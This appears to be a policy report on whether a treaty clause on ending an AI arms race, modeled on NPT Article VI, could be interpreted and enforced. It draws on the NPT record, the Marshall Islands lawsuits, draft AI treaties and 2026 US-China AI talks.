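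Non-nuclear states say that earlier promises have been disowned. In 2019 the United States objected to reaffirming past commitments, as it had in 2005. In 2026 the parties only recalled the "unequivocal undertaking", and qualified it with "in accordance with Article VI". The American delegation said in its closing statement, "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty ..." (quoted in InDepthNews, 2026).

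A government could defend setting aside these commitments by arguing that conference documents are political and reflect the conditions of their time. The missile defense treaty, for example, allowed either side to withdraw, and the United States followed the procedure for doing so. This argument is legally reasonable but politically damaging, because conference documents are the only place where the five nuclear-weapon states have jointly agreed to specific steps for carrying out Article VI. If each new government can set these documents aside, other states have little reason to make concessions in exchange for the next one.

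According to Meyer, all five of the treaty's nuclear-weapon states are modernizing their nuclear forces. Non-nuclear-weapon states see this as proof that the five expect to keep the weapons for decades. The usual defense is that old missiles and submarines wear out, and that replacing them doesn't expand an arsenal. The law mostly supports the five, because Article VI doesn't require them to stop modernizing while they negotiate. China's growth is harder to defend this way because it is adding warheads as well as replacing them.

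The United States and China also used this dispute to argue about who owes the duty. The American delegate, Christopher Yeaw, said that all five have responsibilities under Article VI and that Washington had therefore proposed multilateral talks. China's Sun Xiaobo called the proposal an attempt by the country with the largest arsenal to shift "its special and primary responsibilities" onto others. (Russia's total is slightly larger by SIPRI's count.)

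Article VI binds every party, but China, with 600 warheads, has an obvious reason to refuse a cap while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. The United States wants talks that include China, China wants the United States and Russia to cut first, and both can describe themselves as willing to negotiate. A leading AI state that similarly disagreed about its rival's share of the burden could stall for years without ever refusing to talk.

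### Did broken promises make others less willing to comply?

By the simplest measures, membership and the spread of nuclear weapons, the treaty has held. Only North Korea has withdrawn, as CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes, and no state has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the NPT and its safeguards. In the 1960s, forecasters thought 20 to 25 states might soon have the bomb. Nine have it today, and Scheinman points out that the number has not grown in three decades, because North Korea acquired weapons but South Africa gave up its own.

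This doesn't settle the question, because a treaty can lose support well before any state leaves it. A dissatisfied state might refuse stricter inspections, decline to punish a violator, or stop sending senior officials to meetings.

#### The linkage argument

Knopf (2012), in *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, made the most careful study of the claim that disarmament by the nuclear powers encourages other states to show restraint. He listed the ways the nuclear powers' behavior might affect those states, grouped them under security, the treaty's institutions and bargaining, norms, domestic politics and psychology, and compared each with the arguments against it. He did not test the claim statistically.

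Knopf's summary of the work, the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*, separates direct effects from indirect ones. A direct effect would be a state building a bomb because of what the nuclear powers did. A state could also refuse to help strengthen or enforce the treaty, which would indirectly make it easier for someone else to build one. Knopf thinks fairness is the strongest reason to expect a link between disarmament and nonproliferation. People often react emotionally when others break a bargain, and governments may withhold cooperation even when cooperating would serve their interests.

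He concluded that signs of commitment to disarmament tend to increase support for non-proliferation, but that the effect is probably modest. He also considered whether cuts might alarm allies who rely on American protection and lead them to seek their own nuclear weapons. His earlier research on American security guarantees made him less worried about this, because allies seemed to care more about their relationship with the United States than about the size of its arsenal.

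Knopf's method supports only a tentative conclusion. He showed that neither side's argument could be true everywhere, and inferred that some link between disarmament and nonproliferation probably exists. One of his examples is India, whose leaders often cite China's bomb as a reason for their own. This is evidence that rivals' weapons matter, but much weaker evidence about Article VI, because India never joined the treaty and feared the Chinese arsenal itself more than a broken promise to negotiate about it.

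Brazil is a better example of the indirect effect. In its 2008 defense strategy, Brazil said it would accept no additions to its NPT duties until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. It has not accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. But Brazil also wants to protect its uranium enrichment technology and its nuclear submarine program, so the lack of progress on disarmament may be partly an excuse.

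Skeptics doubt that disarmament makes other states more cooperative on nonproliferation. *Disarmament Versus Nonproliferation?*, an essay on Ford's website, New Paradigms Forum, argues that proliferation problems got worse over two decades in which the superpowers' arsenals were falling sharply. If disarmament did encourage cooperation, those cuts should have produced a good deal of it.

Knopf answers that non-nuclear-weapon states judge intentions rather than warhead totals, so the cuts were the wrong signal. This is plausible and fits what those states say at conferences, but it makes the theory difficult to disprove, because a supporter can always say that the signals weren't strong enough. A fairer test is to look at what happened when American policy changed. The 2005 conference failed after the Bush administration played down earlier commitments, and the 2010 conference succeeded after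 Obama embraced them. That is some evidence for linkage, though two conferences are a very small sample and success meant only agreeing on a document.

A bipartisan commission on American nuclear strategy, which Reif cites, may have made the most defensible version of the claim. In 2009 it doubted that unilateral American cuts would influence North Korea or Iran, but warned that other countries might show less restraint, or give less support to non-proliferation, if the nuclear powers took no further agreed steps.

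#### Does the treaty itself restrain anyone?

Whether broken promises weakened the NPT matters little unless the treaty influenced states' behavior. That influence is hard to measure because states choose whether to join. Countries with no interest in a bomb are more likely to sign, so members would build fewer bombs than non-members even if the treaty did nothing.

CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tallied thirteen quantitative studies of the treaty. Six found that it was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. States that already favor this kind of commitment may be more likely to join. To account for this, Fuhrmann and Lupu's own 2016 study estimated how favorable each state already was and adjusted for it when comparing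 members with non-members. Membership was still associated with a lower likelihood of pursuing nuclear weapons.

This is probably the best statistical evidence that the treaty works. The result depends on how well the estimates capture what governments privately wanted, and few states have ever pursued a bomb, so a handful of cases can change it. Fuhrmann and Lupu also measured only the effect of joining the NPT and did not test whether members behaved differently when the nuclear-weapon states neglected Article VI.

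Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offered a different explanation in a 2015 article, arguing that the superpowers colluded to keep other states from getting the bomb because the early spread of nuclear weapons had disrupted their alliances. In their account, coercing every state would have taken too many resources, so the superpowers needed most states to comply voluntarily under a grand bargain and could then concentrate on the rest. Their evidence includes historical documents on how the NPT came about and data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They conclude that the regime reduced proliferation substantially.

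On this account, the treaty gives a non-nuclear-weapon state confidence that the great powers will stop its rivals from getting nuclear weapons, which is a more immediate benefit than disarmament. The historian Hal Brands stresses this point in *Article Review Forum 68*, a set of reviews (Maddux and Macdonald 2017). That benefit would explain why so many governments have complained about Article VI for fifty years but stayed in the treaty. In the same collection, Leopoldo Nuti argues that Coe and Vaynman paid too little attention to the wider Cold War, including Soviet fears about West Germany.

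If Coe and Vaynman are right, the greater danger to the NPT is that the great powers stop cooperating on enforcement. The 2026 conference gave some support to this worry. Russia called the North Korean issue "closed", and the parties could not agree on even a mild sentence about it.

#### Signs of strain

Barnum and Lo (2020), in *Is the NPT unraveling?*, tested whether nuclear and non-nuclear states were growing apart. They analyzed statements from review conferences with a program called Wordfish. It placed each country on a scale from an emphasis on non-proliferation to an emphasis on disarmament, based on the frequency of words in its statements. They found little evidence that the gap between the two groups had grown.

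The finding gives some reason to doubt decades of warnings that the treaty was about to collapse. But the gap may still be wide even if it has stayed the same size, and diplomatic statements are weak evidence of what governments will do. The study also came out before the failures of 2022 and 2026.

More recent signs are worse, though harder to interpret. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* reports smaller and less senior delegations in 2026, with only four ministers attending to give opening statements. Small states may have stayed away because they were angry about disarmament, expected another failure, or found travel too expensive.

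Meyer thinks the belief that states can be secure without the bomb is eroding, and gives a reason that has little to do with Article VI. Nuclear-armed states attacked Ukraine and Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, but not North Korea, which has them. That could give a government reason to want the bomb even if the five recognized nuclear powers were negotiating diligently. So if more states leave the treaty or break it in the next decade, it will be hard to say how much neglect of Article VI contributed.

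The five nuclear-weapon states have never come close to completing disarmament, so there is no period in which those states kept their promise to compare with the years in which they did not. Researchers can only study smaller changes, such as a new treaty or a friendlier speech, and these usually coincide with other improvements in international relations. The evidence is therefore compatible with disarmament steps having a modest effect on cooperation, or almost none. It gives little support to the view that the treaty will collapse unless the five states disarm.

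An AI treaty could be more vulnerable than the NPT to a modest loss of cooperation. The NPT can survive for decades while its members refuse new duties, because its central ban does not need regular tightening. A cap on training compute would need to be lowered regularly. If the leading AI states neglected their promise to negotiate restraint on themselves, other states might stay in the treaty but refuse the next reduction.

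## Can such a promise be enforced?

Nobody has yet enforced Article VI, and an AI clause copied from it would probably be just as hard to enforce. The Marshall Islands sued over it in 2014, but judges in The Hague and California dismissed the cases without deciding whether any state had broken its promise. A dissatisfied state can still complain at a conference, suspend the treaty or leave it, though suspending or leaving would often harm that state more than the one it accuses.

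### The Marshall Islands sues nine states

Between 1946 and 1958 the United States exploded 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, Pacific islands it then administered for the United Nations. The Marshall Islands, now independent, joined the NPT in 1995. On 24 April 2014 it filed a case at the International Court of Justice against each of the nine nuclear-armed states, accusing them of failing to negotiate nuclear disarmament and an end to the arms race. India, Pakistan and Israel had never joined the treaty, so the claims against them rested on customary law.

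The Court can decide a lawsuit only between states that have accepted its authority. Some states do this in advance by filing a general declaration. According to Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases*, a law firm's note, three of the nine nuclear-armed states had declarations in force: Pakistan (from 1960), India (1974) and the United Kingdom (2004). The Marshall Islands invited the other six to accept the Court's authority for this one matter. None did, so the cases against the United States, Russia, China, France, Israel and North Korea never began. The United States and China could avoid a lawsuit over an AI treaty in the same way, unless the treaty gave the Court authority.

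The International Court of Justice's *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016), the judgment in the British case, sets out the Marshall Islands' claim that the United Kingdom had failed to meet the demanding standard of the 1996 advisory opinion by neither pursuing disarmament negotiations in good faith nor bringing them to a conclusion. The Marshall Islands also accused the United Kingdom of preventing other states from meeting their own Article VI obligations by opposing most countries' efforts to start talks.

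The United Kingdom was improving its nuclear weapons and planned to keep them indefinitely. Article VI does not require states to freeze their arsenals, so the Marshall Islands argued, in its boldest claim, that modernizing while failing to negotiate showed a lack of good faith. It asked the judges to order the United Kingdom to comply within a year, if necessary by starting negotiations on a disarmament convention.

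### Why the judges dismissed the cases

The United Kingdom raised five objections. It argued that the two countries had no legal dispute, that the judges could not decide the case without the other nuclear powers, and that a ruling would have no practical effect. The other two objections relied on exceptions in the countries' declarations. On 5 October 2016 the judges upheld the objection that there was no dispute and did not consider the rest.

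For the Court, a dispute exists only if two states hold clearly opposite views on whether one of them has met an obligation. The judges said the Marshall Islands also had to show that the United Kingdom "was aware, or could not have been unaware" of the opposition before the lawsuit began. They rejected all the evidence it offered:

- **A speech at the UN in September 2013.** The Marshallese foreign minister urged all nuclear-armed states to "intensify efforts" toward disarmament. The judges read this as encouragement, because he had not accused anyone of breaking the law.
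- **A statement in Nayarit, Mexico, in February 2014.** The Marshall Islands said that states with nuclear arsenals were "failing to fulfil their legal obligations". But the United Kingdom was not there, the conference was about the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, and the statement did not mention anything specific that the British had done.
- **Votes in the General Assembly.** In December 2013 the Marshall Islands voted for a resolution demanding urgent compliance with disarmament obligations, and the United Kingdom voted against it. The judges replied that such resolutions contain many proposals, so a vote does not reveal a state's view on each one.
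- **British conduct.** The judges thought this proved little when nobody had told the United Kingdom which of its actions were supposed to be illegal.
- **The lawsuit itself.** The judges said a state must have a chance to respond to an accusation before it faces a case, so an application cannot create the dispute it depends on.

The Marshall Islands admitted that it had never raised the matter with the British directly, even though senior British officials had visited the islands.

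The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and President Ronny Abraham used his casting vote to uphold the objection to jurisdiction. They upheld the same objection by nine votes to seven in the cases against India and Pakistan. The International Court of Justice's *The Court upholds the objection to jurisdiction raised by India* (2016) gives almost identical reasons.

Six of the eight judges who sided with the United Kingdom came from nuclear-armed states, according to a list from the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, a disarmament group. The other two came from Italy and Japan, which rely on American nuclear protection. No judge from a nuclear-armed state voted the other way. This pattern does not prove bias. Judge Abraham, one of the eight, said he had once had reservations about the case law on what counts as a dispute but now felt bound to follow it.

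#### The dissenters' objection

Yusuf (2016), in *Dissenting opinion of Vice-President Yusuf*, argued that the majority had invented the awareness test. Earlier judges had asked whether two states disagreed, an objective question, and not what the accused government knew. He also found the test contradictory. The majority accepted that a state need not give notice before suing, but he could not see how the other side would become aware of a complaint without some notice. Sebutinde (2016), in *Separate opinion of Judge Sebutinde*, called the test formalistic and regretted that the Court had disposed of such an important case so early.

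Yusuf argued that the Marshall Islands could cure the defect by suing again, since the United Kingdom now knew about the complaint. Even Judge Hisashi Owada, who voted with the majority, thought a new application might avoid the same objection. By 2016 the two countries had been arguing about Article VI in court for more than a year, so a rule that could have made them start over seems to have helped no one.

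Still, the Marshall Islands could have met the majority's test with one letter to London that named Article VI and listed what the British had done wrong. A future claimant under an AI treaty should send such a letter before it sues. But as Judge Peter Tomka pointed out, a state with advance warning can withdraw its acceptance of the Court's authority before the case is filed. In February 2017 the United Kingdom changed its acceptance to exclude disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear-weapon states also take part.

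#### The harder problem

Tomka's position is more discouraging for an AI clause than the awareness test. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 5 October 2016* (2016) reports that he found a genuine dispute but would have dismissed the case anyway. In his view, judges cannot tell whether one nuclear power has negotiated honestly without hearing from the others, because each state's position depends on the others'. In the British case, the judges split evenly on whether a dispute existed, but because of his vote they decided by nine to seven not to proceed to the merits.

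The same difficulty would arise if a smaller state sued only the United States for stalling on AI limits. The American lawyers would blame China, and the judges would need China in court too, because otherwise they would have no Chinese witnesses or documents to check that claim against.

Winning might not have achieved much either. The judges could have ordered the United Kingdom to negotiate, but they could not have made the other nuclear powers take part. If a state ignores a judgment, the winner's main recourse is the UN Security Council, where all five nuclear-weapon states have a veto. A ruling would still have had political value, because governments have argued for decades about whether the nuclear-weapon states are breaking Article VI, and the Court has never decided the question.

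### The case in American courts

The Marshall Islands also sued the United States in a federal court in California in April 2014. It asked the judge to declare the United States in breach of Article VI and to order it to call disarmament negotiations within a year. The judge dismissed the case in 2015, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the dismissal on 31 July 2017.

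McKeown (2017), writing for the appeals court in *Republic of the Marshall Islands v. United States of America*, relied mainly on the ground that Article VI is not self-executing, which means that American judges cannot apply it directly. She read "undertakes to pursue" as a promise that politicians would act later. She also thought that "effective measures" gave judges no standard to apply, because negotiators and nuclear experts should decide what would be effective.

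The Marshall Islands therefore had no standing to sue, because a court cannot repair the harm from breaking a promise it cannot enforce. The lower court had also found no standing, but on the ground that an order to one country would not produce an agreement among many.

McKeown also held that the case raised a political question, one the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress. The president decides when, where and whether to negotiate with other countries. She wrote that supervising those talks would make the courts a "nanny to the executive".

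The American government conceded during the case that the NPT is legally binding and that a breach could have consequences under international law. This carried little risk, since it had not accepted the International Court of Justice's authority. In 1969, Senator William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, assured his colleagues that nobody would be able to enforce the treaty against the United States. McKeown thought Fulbright's dismissive view of the treaty was legally wrong, but she used it as evidence that the Senate had not expected judges to apply Article VI.

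Miotti and Wasil's AI clause repeats both phrases that troubled McKeown, so an American court would very likely treat it the same way. Their compute cap would be easier to enforce. Congress could make it a crime to train a system using more than 10^24 FLOP, and prosecutors could then charge companies that did. Even a clearly written law ordering the president to negotiate would face McKeown's constitutional objection.

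### Complaining, suspending and leaving

The NPT gives no body the power to rule on whether a nuclear-weapon state has kept its promise. As McKeown notes, the parties agreed at the 2010 review conference that states should pursue concerns about compliance "by diplomatic means". Review conferences work by consensus, so an accused state can block any criticism of itself in the final document.

Under the 2016 judgment, a state can still prove that a dispute exists by citing a statement made at an international meeting, if the statement is specific enough and the accused state is likely to know of it. A delegate would probably have satisfied the judges by naming the United Kingdom, describing its conduct and saying, with British diplomats in the room, that the conduct breached Article VI.

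#### Suspension for material breach

Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets states respond to a material breach. This means either repudiating the treaty or violating a provision that is essential to its purpose. When a treaty has many parties, Article 60 offers three responses:

- All the other parties can unanimously suspend or end the treaty, either for the offender alone or for everyone.
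- A party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.
- Any party can suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes the position of every party.

A state that wants to use Article 60 normally has to notify the other parties and give them three months to object.

A non-nuclear-weapon state could reasonably call Article VI essential to the NPT bargain. The other requirements would be harder to meet. A unanimous vote against one nuclear-weapon state would need the support of the other four. A secret bomb program might radically change the position of every party, but stalled talks leave those positions roughly unchanged. Since no court has found a breach, a state that suspended the treaty on its own judgment might itself be breaking it.

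Suspension is also a poor remedy for a failure to negotiate, because it would not bring the nuclear-weapon states any closer to negotiating. It would free a non-nuclear-weapon state to build a bomb, but most of these states don't want to, and doing so would alarm their neighbors.

If the United States and China made a bilateral AI treaty, either could suspend or end it if the other committed a material breach. The threat to do so would carry more weight, because each would fear the other's return to unlimited training. But a government that acted on the threat would restart the race it had wanted to limit through negotiation.

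#### Withdrawal

Article X of the NPT lets a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council and explain what the events are. Since each party judges this for itself, a government could cite the failure of disarmament as grounds for leaving.

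No state has left the treaty in protest over Article VI. North Korea, the only state to announce its withdrawal, did so in January 2003 and blamed American threats. The Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, but Scher and colleagues observe that these did not stop the program. A state that left over Article VI would probably face suspicion that it also wanted a bomb.

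A dissatisfied state can stay in the treaty and withhold cooperation it doesn't owe, as Brazil has done by refusing stricter inspections. The state loses much less this way than by leaving. Withholding cooperation can inconvenience the nuclear-weapon states, but it also weakens the checks that protect everyone else.

### What the AI drafts would allow

Miotti and Wasil's draft covers disputes in Article XII and withdrawal in Article XIII. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) draft covers them in Articles XI and XV and is much stricter.

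| | NPT | Miotti and Wasil | Scher and colleagues (MIRI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to complain | Diplomacy, and a conference normally every five years | Consultation, and a conference every year | Notice to the accused, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days |
| Who decides | Nobody | Nobody, unless both sides agree on someone | An Executive Council, at first the United States and China |
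| Penalties for a breach | None listed | None listed | More monitoring, loss of AI hardware, calls for sanctions, recommended use of force |
| Notice before leaving | Three months | Six months | Twelve months |
| What a departing state must do | Explain its reasons | Explain its reasons | Remove or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment |

#### Miotti and Wasil's draft

Suppose Brazil believed that the United States was refusing to negotiate seriously about an AI arms race. Under Article XII, it could ask for consultations. If these failed, the two countries would have to settle the matter by peaceful means "of the parties' choice", which could include a mediator or a court. The United States could reject every means Brazil suggested, and Brazil could do nothing more under that article.

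Brazil could also complain at the annual conference in Geneva. Under the draft, states are to report suspected work on highly dangerous AI to the Security Council, but a refusal to negotiate is not work on AI. Both leading AI states could also veto any response. Suspension under Article 60 would be difficult too, because the treaty's main purpose is the compute cap. The United States could argue that it was respecting the cap and that Article IX was secondary.

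The remaining problem is withdrawal, which takes effect six months after notice. Washington would worry if China withdrew, but hardly if Brazil did, assuming Brazil has no large AI projects. At the per-chip rate that Scher and colleagues assume for a hidden cluster of 16 H100s, 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about three hours. Since Miotti and Wasil's draft doesn't limit stocks of chips, a leading AI state could give notice, prepare during the six months and exceed the cap on the day its withdrawal took effect.

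The exit clause therefore gives the United States and China leverage over each other but gives other countries very little. Even between those two it is a crude tool, because a government annoyed by slow talks would have to threaten to abandon the ban on superintelligence, and its rival might well conclude that it was bluffing.

#### The MIRI draft

The MIRI process borrows from the Chemical Weapons Convention but shortens that treaty's ten-day limit for clarification to five days, because digital developments can spread quickly. If the accused state's answer did not settle the matter, the complaining state could take it to the Executive Council and ask for an inspection of a suspected site. The council could then impose the penalties in the table.

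These rules would help a state that suspected a hidden data center in a third country. They would help much less against the United States or China, because an inspection needs the consent of both. A majority on the two-member council also requires both votes, so neither country would have much reason to fear a finding against itself.

The process also wouldn't cover a refusal to negotiate further limits, because the draft doesn't oblige anyone to negotiate them. If a later version added such a duty, Article XI would at least give other states a formal way to complain. But the five-day deadline, though sensible for explaining a suspicious building, is too short for judging good faith, which usually requires evidence from years of talks.

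Stalling in negotiations would not by itself justify sabotage or military force either. Article XII reserves these, the draft's most drastic remedies, for efforts to develop or deploy superintelligence.

Leaving the treaty would be very expensive for a country with a large AI industry. It would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters during the twelve months' notice, and other states could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say these conditions go beyond any precedent they could readily find. The conditions make the ban safer, but they also leave smaller states unable to threaten to withdraw if the leaders neglect their promises.

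Scher and colleagues mention one measure that would work between the leading states. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's chip clusters that would let either country permanently shut down the other's. They suggest this to discourage withdrawal, and it might do that well. But neither government seems likely to use the switches to punish bad-faith negotiation, since the other could immediately do the same.

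## What would the clause require the United States and China to do?

The clause would require the United States and China to hold serious talks about limiting their AI race and to be open to changing their positions. It probably wouldn't require them to stop training larger systems during the talks or to agree to a pause. The talks they held in 2026 would meet only part of the duty, because the two governments have agreed mostly to exchange information.

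If both countries joined a treaty with a clause closely modeled on Article VI, each would have to negotiate in good faith on effective measures to end the AI arms race "at an early date". This wording is roughly that of Miotti and Wasil's Article IX, with the last phrase restored from the NPT. No court has interpreted such a clause, so the answers in this section are inferences.

### Who would owe the duty

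If the clause bound every party, as Article VI does, nobody would have to decide which states lead in AI. That question would arise only if the treaty gave the leading states heavier duties, or if another state complained that one of them was not doing its share.

The NPT's test for a nuclear-weapon state, an explosion before 1967, is easy to apply because an explosion is hard to hide. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a training run above a certain size, but often only the company knows how much computation it used. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by naming the United States and China, though a fixed list could go out of date within a few years.

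Which country leads also depends on the measure. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from a small minority of the traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models. But US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was probably many years behind in chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China could quote him to argue that the United States owes most of the duty, much as it already argues from the number of American warheads.

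Renting computing power across borders also makes it harder to tell which states the duty covers. Chinese companies can rent American chips in data centers abroad, which is why the United States tightened its rules on remote access in November 2026. If a Chinese company trained a leading system in a rented data center in Malaysia, China could regulate the company and Malaysia could regulate the data center. The most practical reading of the clause is that the duty to negotiate covers any state able to stop the training run.

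The United States and China could hardly deny that they are leading AI states. In May 2026 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called them "two leading AI powers", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September Bessent called them "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world", as quoted in Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). The two countries would be more likely to argue about how to divide the duty between them, and without a body to settle that dispute, each would decide its own share.

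### What counts as an AI arms race

On a narrow reading, an AI arms race is a competition in weapons that use AI, such as drones and targeting software. A wider reading also includes the competition to build the most capable general-purpose systems, where private companies do most of the work. A government that wanted to minimize its obligations would choose the narrow reading.

The wider reading is a better fit for a treaty that caps training compute, because such a cap applies to general-purpose systems whether or not an army uses them. Both governments' statements about AI also support it. Lonergan quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins" and a Chinese five-year plan that urges the country to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development". Bessent has said that American labs must keep their lead because it is the best defense against dangerous Chinese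 models. Such statements would make it awkward for either government to tell a tribunal that its companies were only competing for customers.

Private ownership of AI companies is less of an obstacle than it might seem, because the duty is to negotiate. A state that complained about the United States would need to show that the government had refused to discuss limits it could impose on OpenAI. It would not need to prove that OpenAI's actions were legally the government's. Article VI similarly covers American missiles even though private contractors build them.

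A clause about an arms race between states probably wouldn't oblige Washington to slow competition between American companies for its own sake. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, would compete with each other even if China had no AI industry. But any limit Washington agreed on with Beijing would apply to both companies.

### Which measures are effective, and is a pause one of them?

In 1968, the treaty's negotiators settled on the word "effective" after failing to agree on whether to mention verification. An effective AI measure would presumably have to restrain something that drives the race and let the other side check that the restraint is real. A cap on training compute would restrain one such driver, and each side could check the other's compliance as long as inspectors could find the large chip clusters. A joint statement in favor of responsible AI would not meet either requirement.

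Partial steps should count toward the duty more easily than they do under Article VI. Joyner argues that only steps toward complete elimination count under that article, but his argument depends on the words "nuclear disarmament", and the AI clause has no such end point. A ceiling on the largest training runs, a limit on new chip clusters or a rule that systems must pass agreed tests before release would all count as measures to slow or end the race.

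The two countries could discuss a collective pause, but the clause would not require them to agree to one. If China proposed a pause, the United States could reject it after a proper discussion, as long as it gave reasons and was willing to consider some other limit. Refusing to discuss any limit would be much harder to defend.

If the treaty named a pause as the goal, refusing on principle to discuss one would probably be a breach. Whether the parties also had to reach an agreement on a pause would be disputed, just as the 1996 advisory opinion led to dispute over whether states must conclude an agreement on nuclear disarmament.

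### What "at an early date" could mean

The NPT does not specify how many months or years "at an early date" means. One way to interpret the phrase is to ask how much the activity under discussion will have changed by the time the talks end.

In November 2026, METR, a research group that tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of software tasks the best models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and looks for the length at which a model succeeds half the time. At that rate, the length would double about 6.7 times during a two-year negotiation, making the tasks roughly a hundred times longer.

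The best public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours in November 2026. A hundredfold increase would raise that to about 2,700 hours, or sixteen months of full-time work for one person.

The table shows the same calculation for other periods, and for a trend that runs at half the speed.

| Length of talks | A comparable period | Growth if tasks double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7.2 months |
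|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | The time for negotiation in the River Uruguay treaty | 3 times | 2 times |
| 12 months | The gap between conferences in Miotti and Wasil's draft | 10 times | 3 times |
| 16 months | From the NPT's extension in 1995 to a finished test ban text | 22 times | 5 times |
| 24 months | | 100 times | 10 times |
| 5 years | The normal gap between NPT review conferences | 100,000 times | 320 times |

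The trend may not hold, so the last row is not a forecast. Progress could slow if companies ran short of chips or electricity, or speed up as AI does more of the research. METR put the length at about an hour in March 2025, and a rise to 27 hours in twenty months implies a doubling time of about 4.2 months. At that rate, the length would grow fiftyfold in two years. This comparison is rough because METR added new and harder tasks along the way. The tasks are also mostly software work, and a system that can do a task a hundred times longer isn't a hundred times more dangerous.

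Still, even at half the speed, the rise would be tenfold in two years, and a limit designed around the models that existed at the first meeting would apply to very different ones. So the most sensible reading of "at an early date" is probably that the parties start talks within weeks of the treaty's entry into force and agree on a first measure within about a year.

A tribunal would be unlikely to turn that into a strict deadline, since the parties could have specified one but didn't. It could more easily use the figures to judge whether a delay was abnormal. Arms control negotiators often let six months pass between sessions. If AI systems could do tasks three times as long after such a break, the government that asked for it should have a good explanation. It might have one, since officials may need months to study a technical proposal, especially when AI is advancing quickly.

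### Required, forbidden and left open

Assume that the clause contains no standstill and doesn't name a goal such as a pause. It would then **clearly require** each government to:

- open talks about limiting the race and keep them going, through officials with the authority to discuss limits;
- answer the other side's proposals in reasonable time, with reasons for rejecting them;
- be willing to consider at least one real limit on AI development in its own country, including development by private companies;
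- discuss the other side's main concerns, even the unwelcome ones. For the United States these would include its chip export controls, and for China the cyberattacks that Bessent says people carry out with Chinese models.

It would **clearly forbid** a government to:

- refuse to meet, or break off the talks without justification;
- cause abnormal delays, for example by canceling one session after another while its companies released more capable systems;
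- reject in principle every limit that would apply to itself;
- ignore a procedure or timetable that the two sides had agreed for the talks;
- attend only for show, with instructions never to accept anything. This would be a breach, but a very hard one to prove.

The clause would leave open most of what the United States and China would argue about. A government could take the same action in good faith or in bad faith, depending on the circumstances.

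**Larger training runs.** A state would probably not breach the clause by letting its companies train larger systems during the talks, because a promise to negotiate doesn't normally require the parties to pause their activities while they talk. A run above a compute cap in the same treaty would breach the cap, not the negotiation clause. The argument against a larger run would be strongest if the two sides were discussing a specific threshold. Suppose they were close to banning systems above 10^27 FLOP, and one of them hurried to finish such a system and released it for anyone to download. The other could fairly say that this left little to negotiate about that system. An ordinary run that the company had planned for a year would be much weaker evidence of bad faith.

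**New data centers** also belong on the open list, and the case against them is weaker than the case against training runs. A data center doesn't commit anyone to a particular system, and a later agreement could require its owner to register it, admit inspectors or switch off some of the chips. China might object that a large American building program would let the United States race ahead if the talks failed, but Spain made a similar complaint in the Lake Lanoux case and lost. The program would look more suspicious if a government told its officials to prolong the talks until the buildings were finished.

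The clause wouldn't by itself require the United States to lift its export controls on chips. States may generally decide what they export, and a duty to negotiate with a rival doesn't oblige a government to trade with it. The controls could even serve the clause's aim, though one-sidedly, by slowing China's AI development. China would reply that the United States was using the talks to lock in its lead. The timing of new controls might support that complaint but probably wouldn't prove it. Refusing to discuss the controls at all would weaken the American claim to good faith more than the controls themselves, because good faith requires each side to consider the other's interests.

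A state could also reject any one proposal, criticize its rival in public and prepare for the talks to fail, as governments do in ordinary negotiations.

### What the two governments have agreed

The United States and China have talked about AI on and off since 2024. Officials met in Geneva that May, and in November President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

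After President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. By July they were planning talks for September, which would be the first of the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September and discussed trade and AI (Reuters, *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI*, 2026). The American side proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. Bessent said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency".

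Xi then came to Washington for a state visit. On the morning of 24 September, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also", according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi sounded more open to limits, saying that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

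The results of the visit were modest. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the official Chinese list, where AI is seventh. The two countries set up an AI dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents. The American version is almost identical but uses the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

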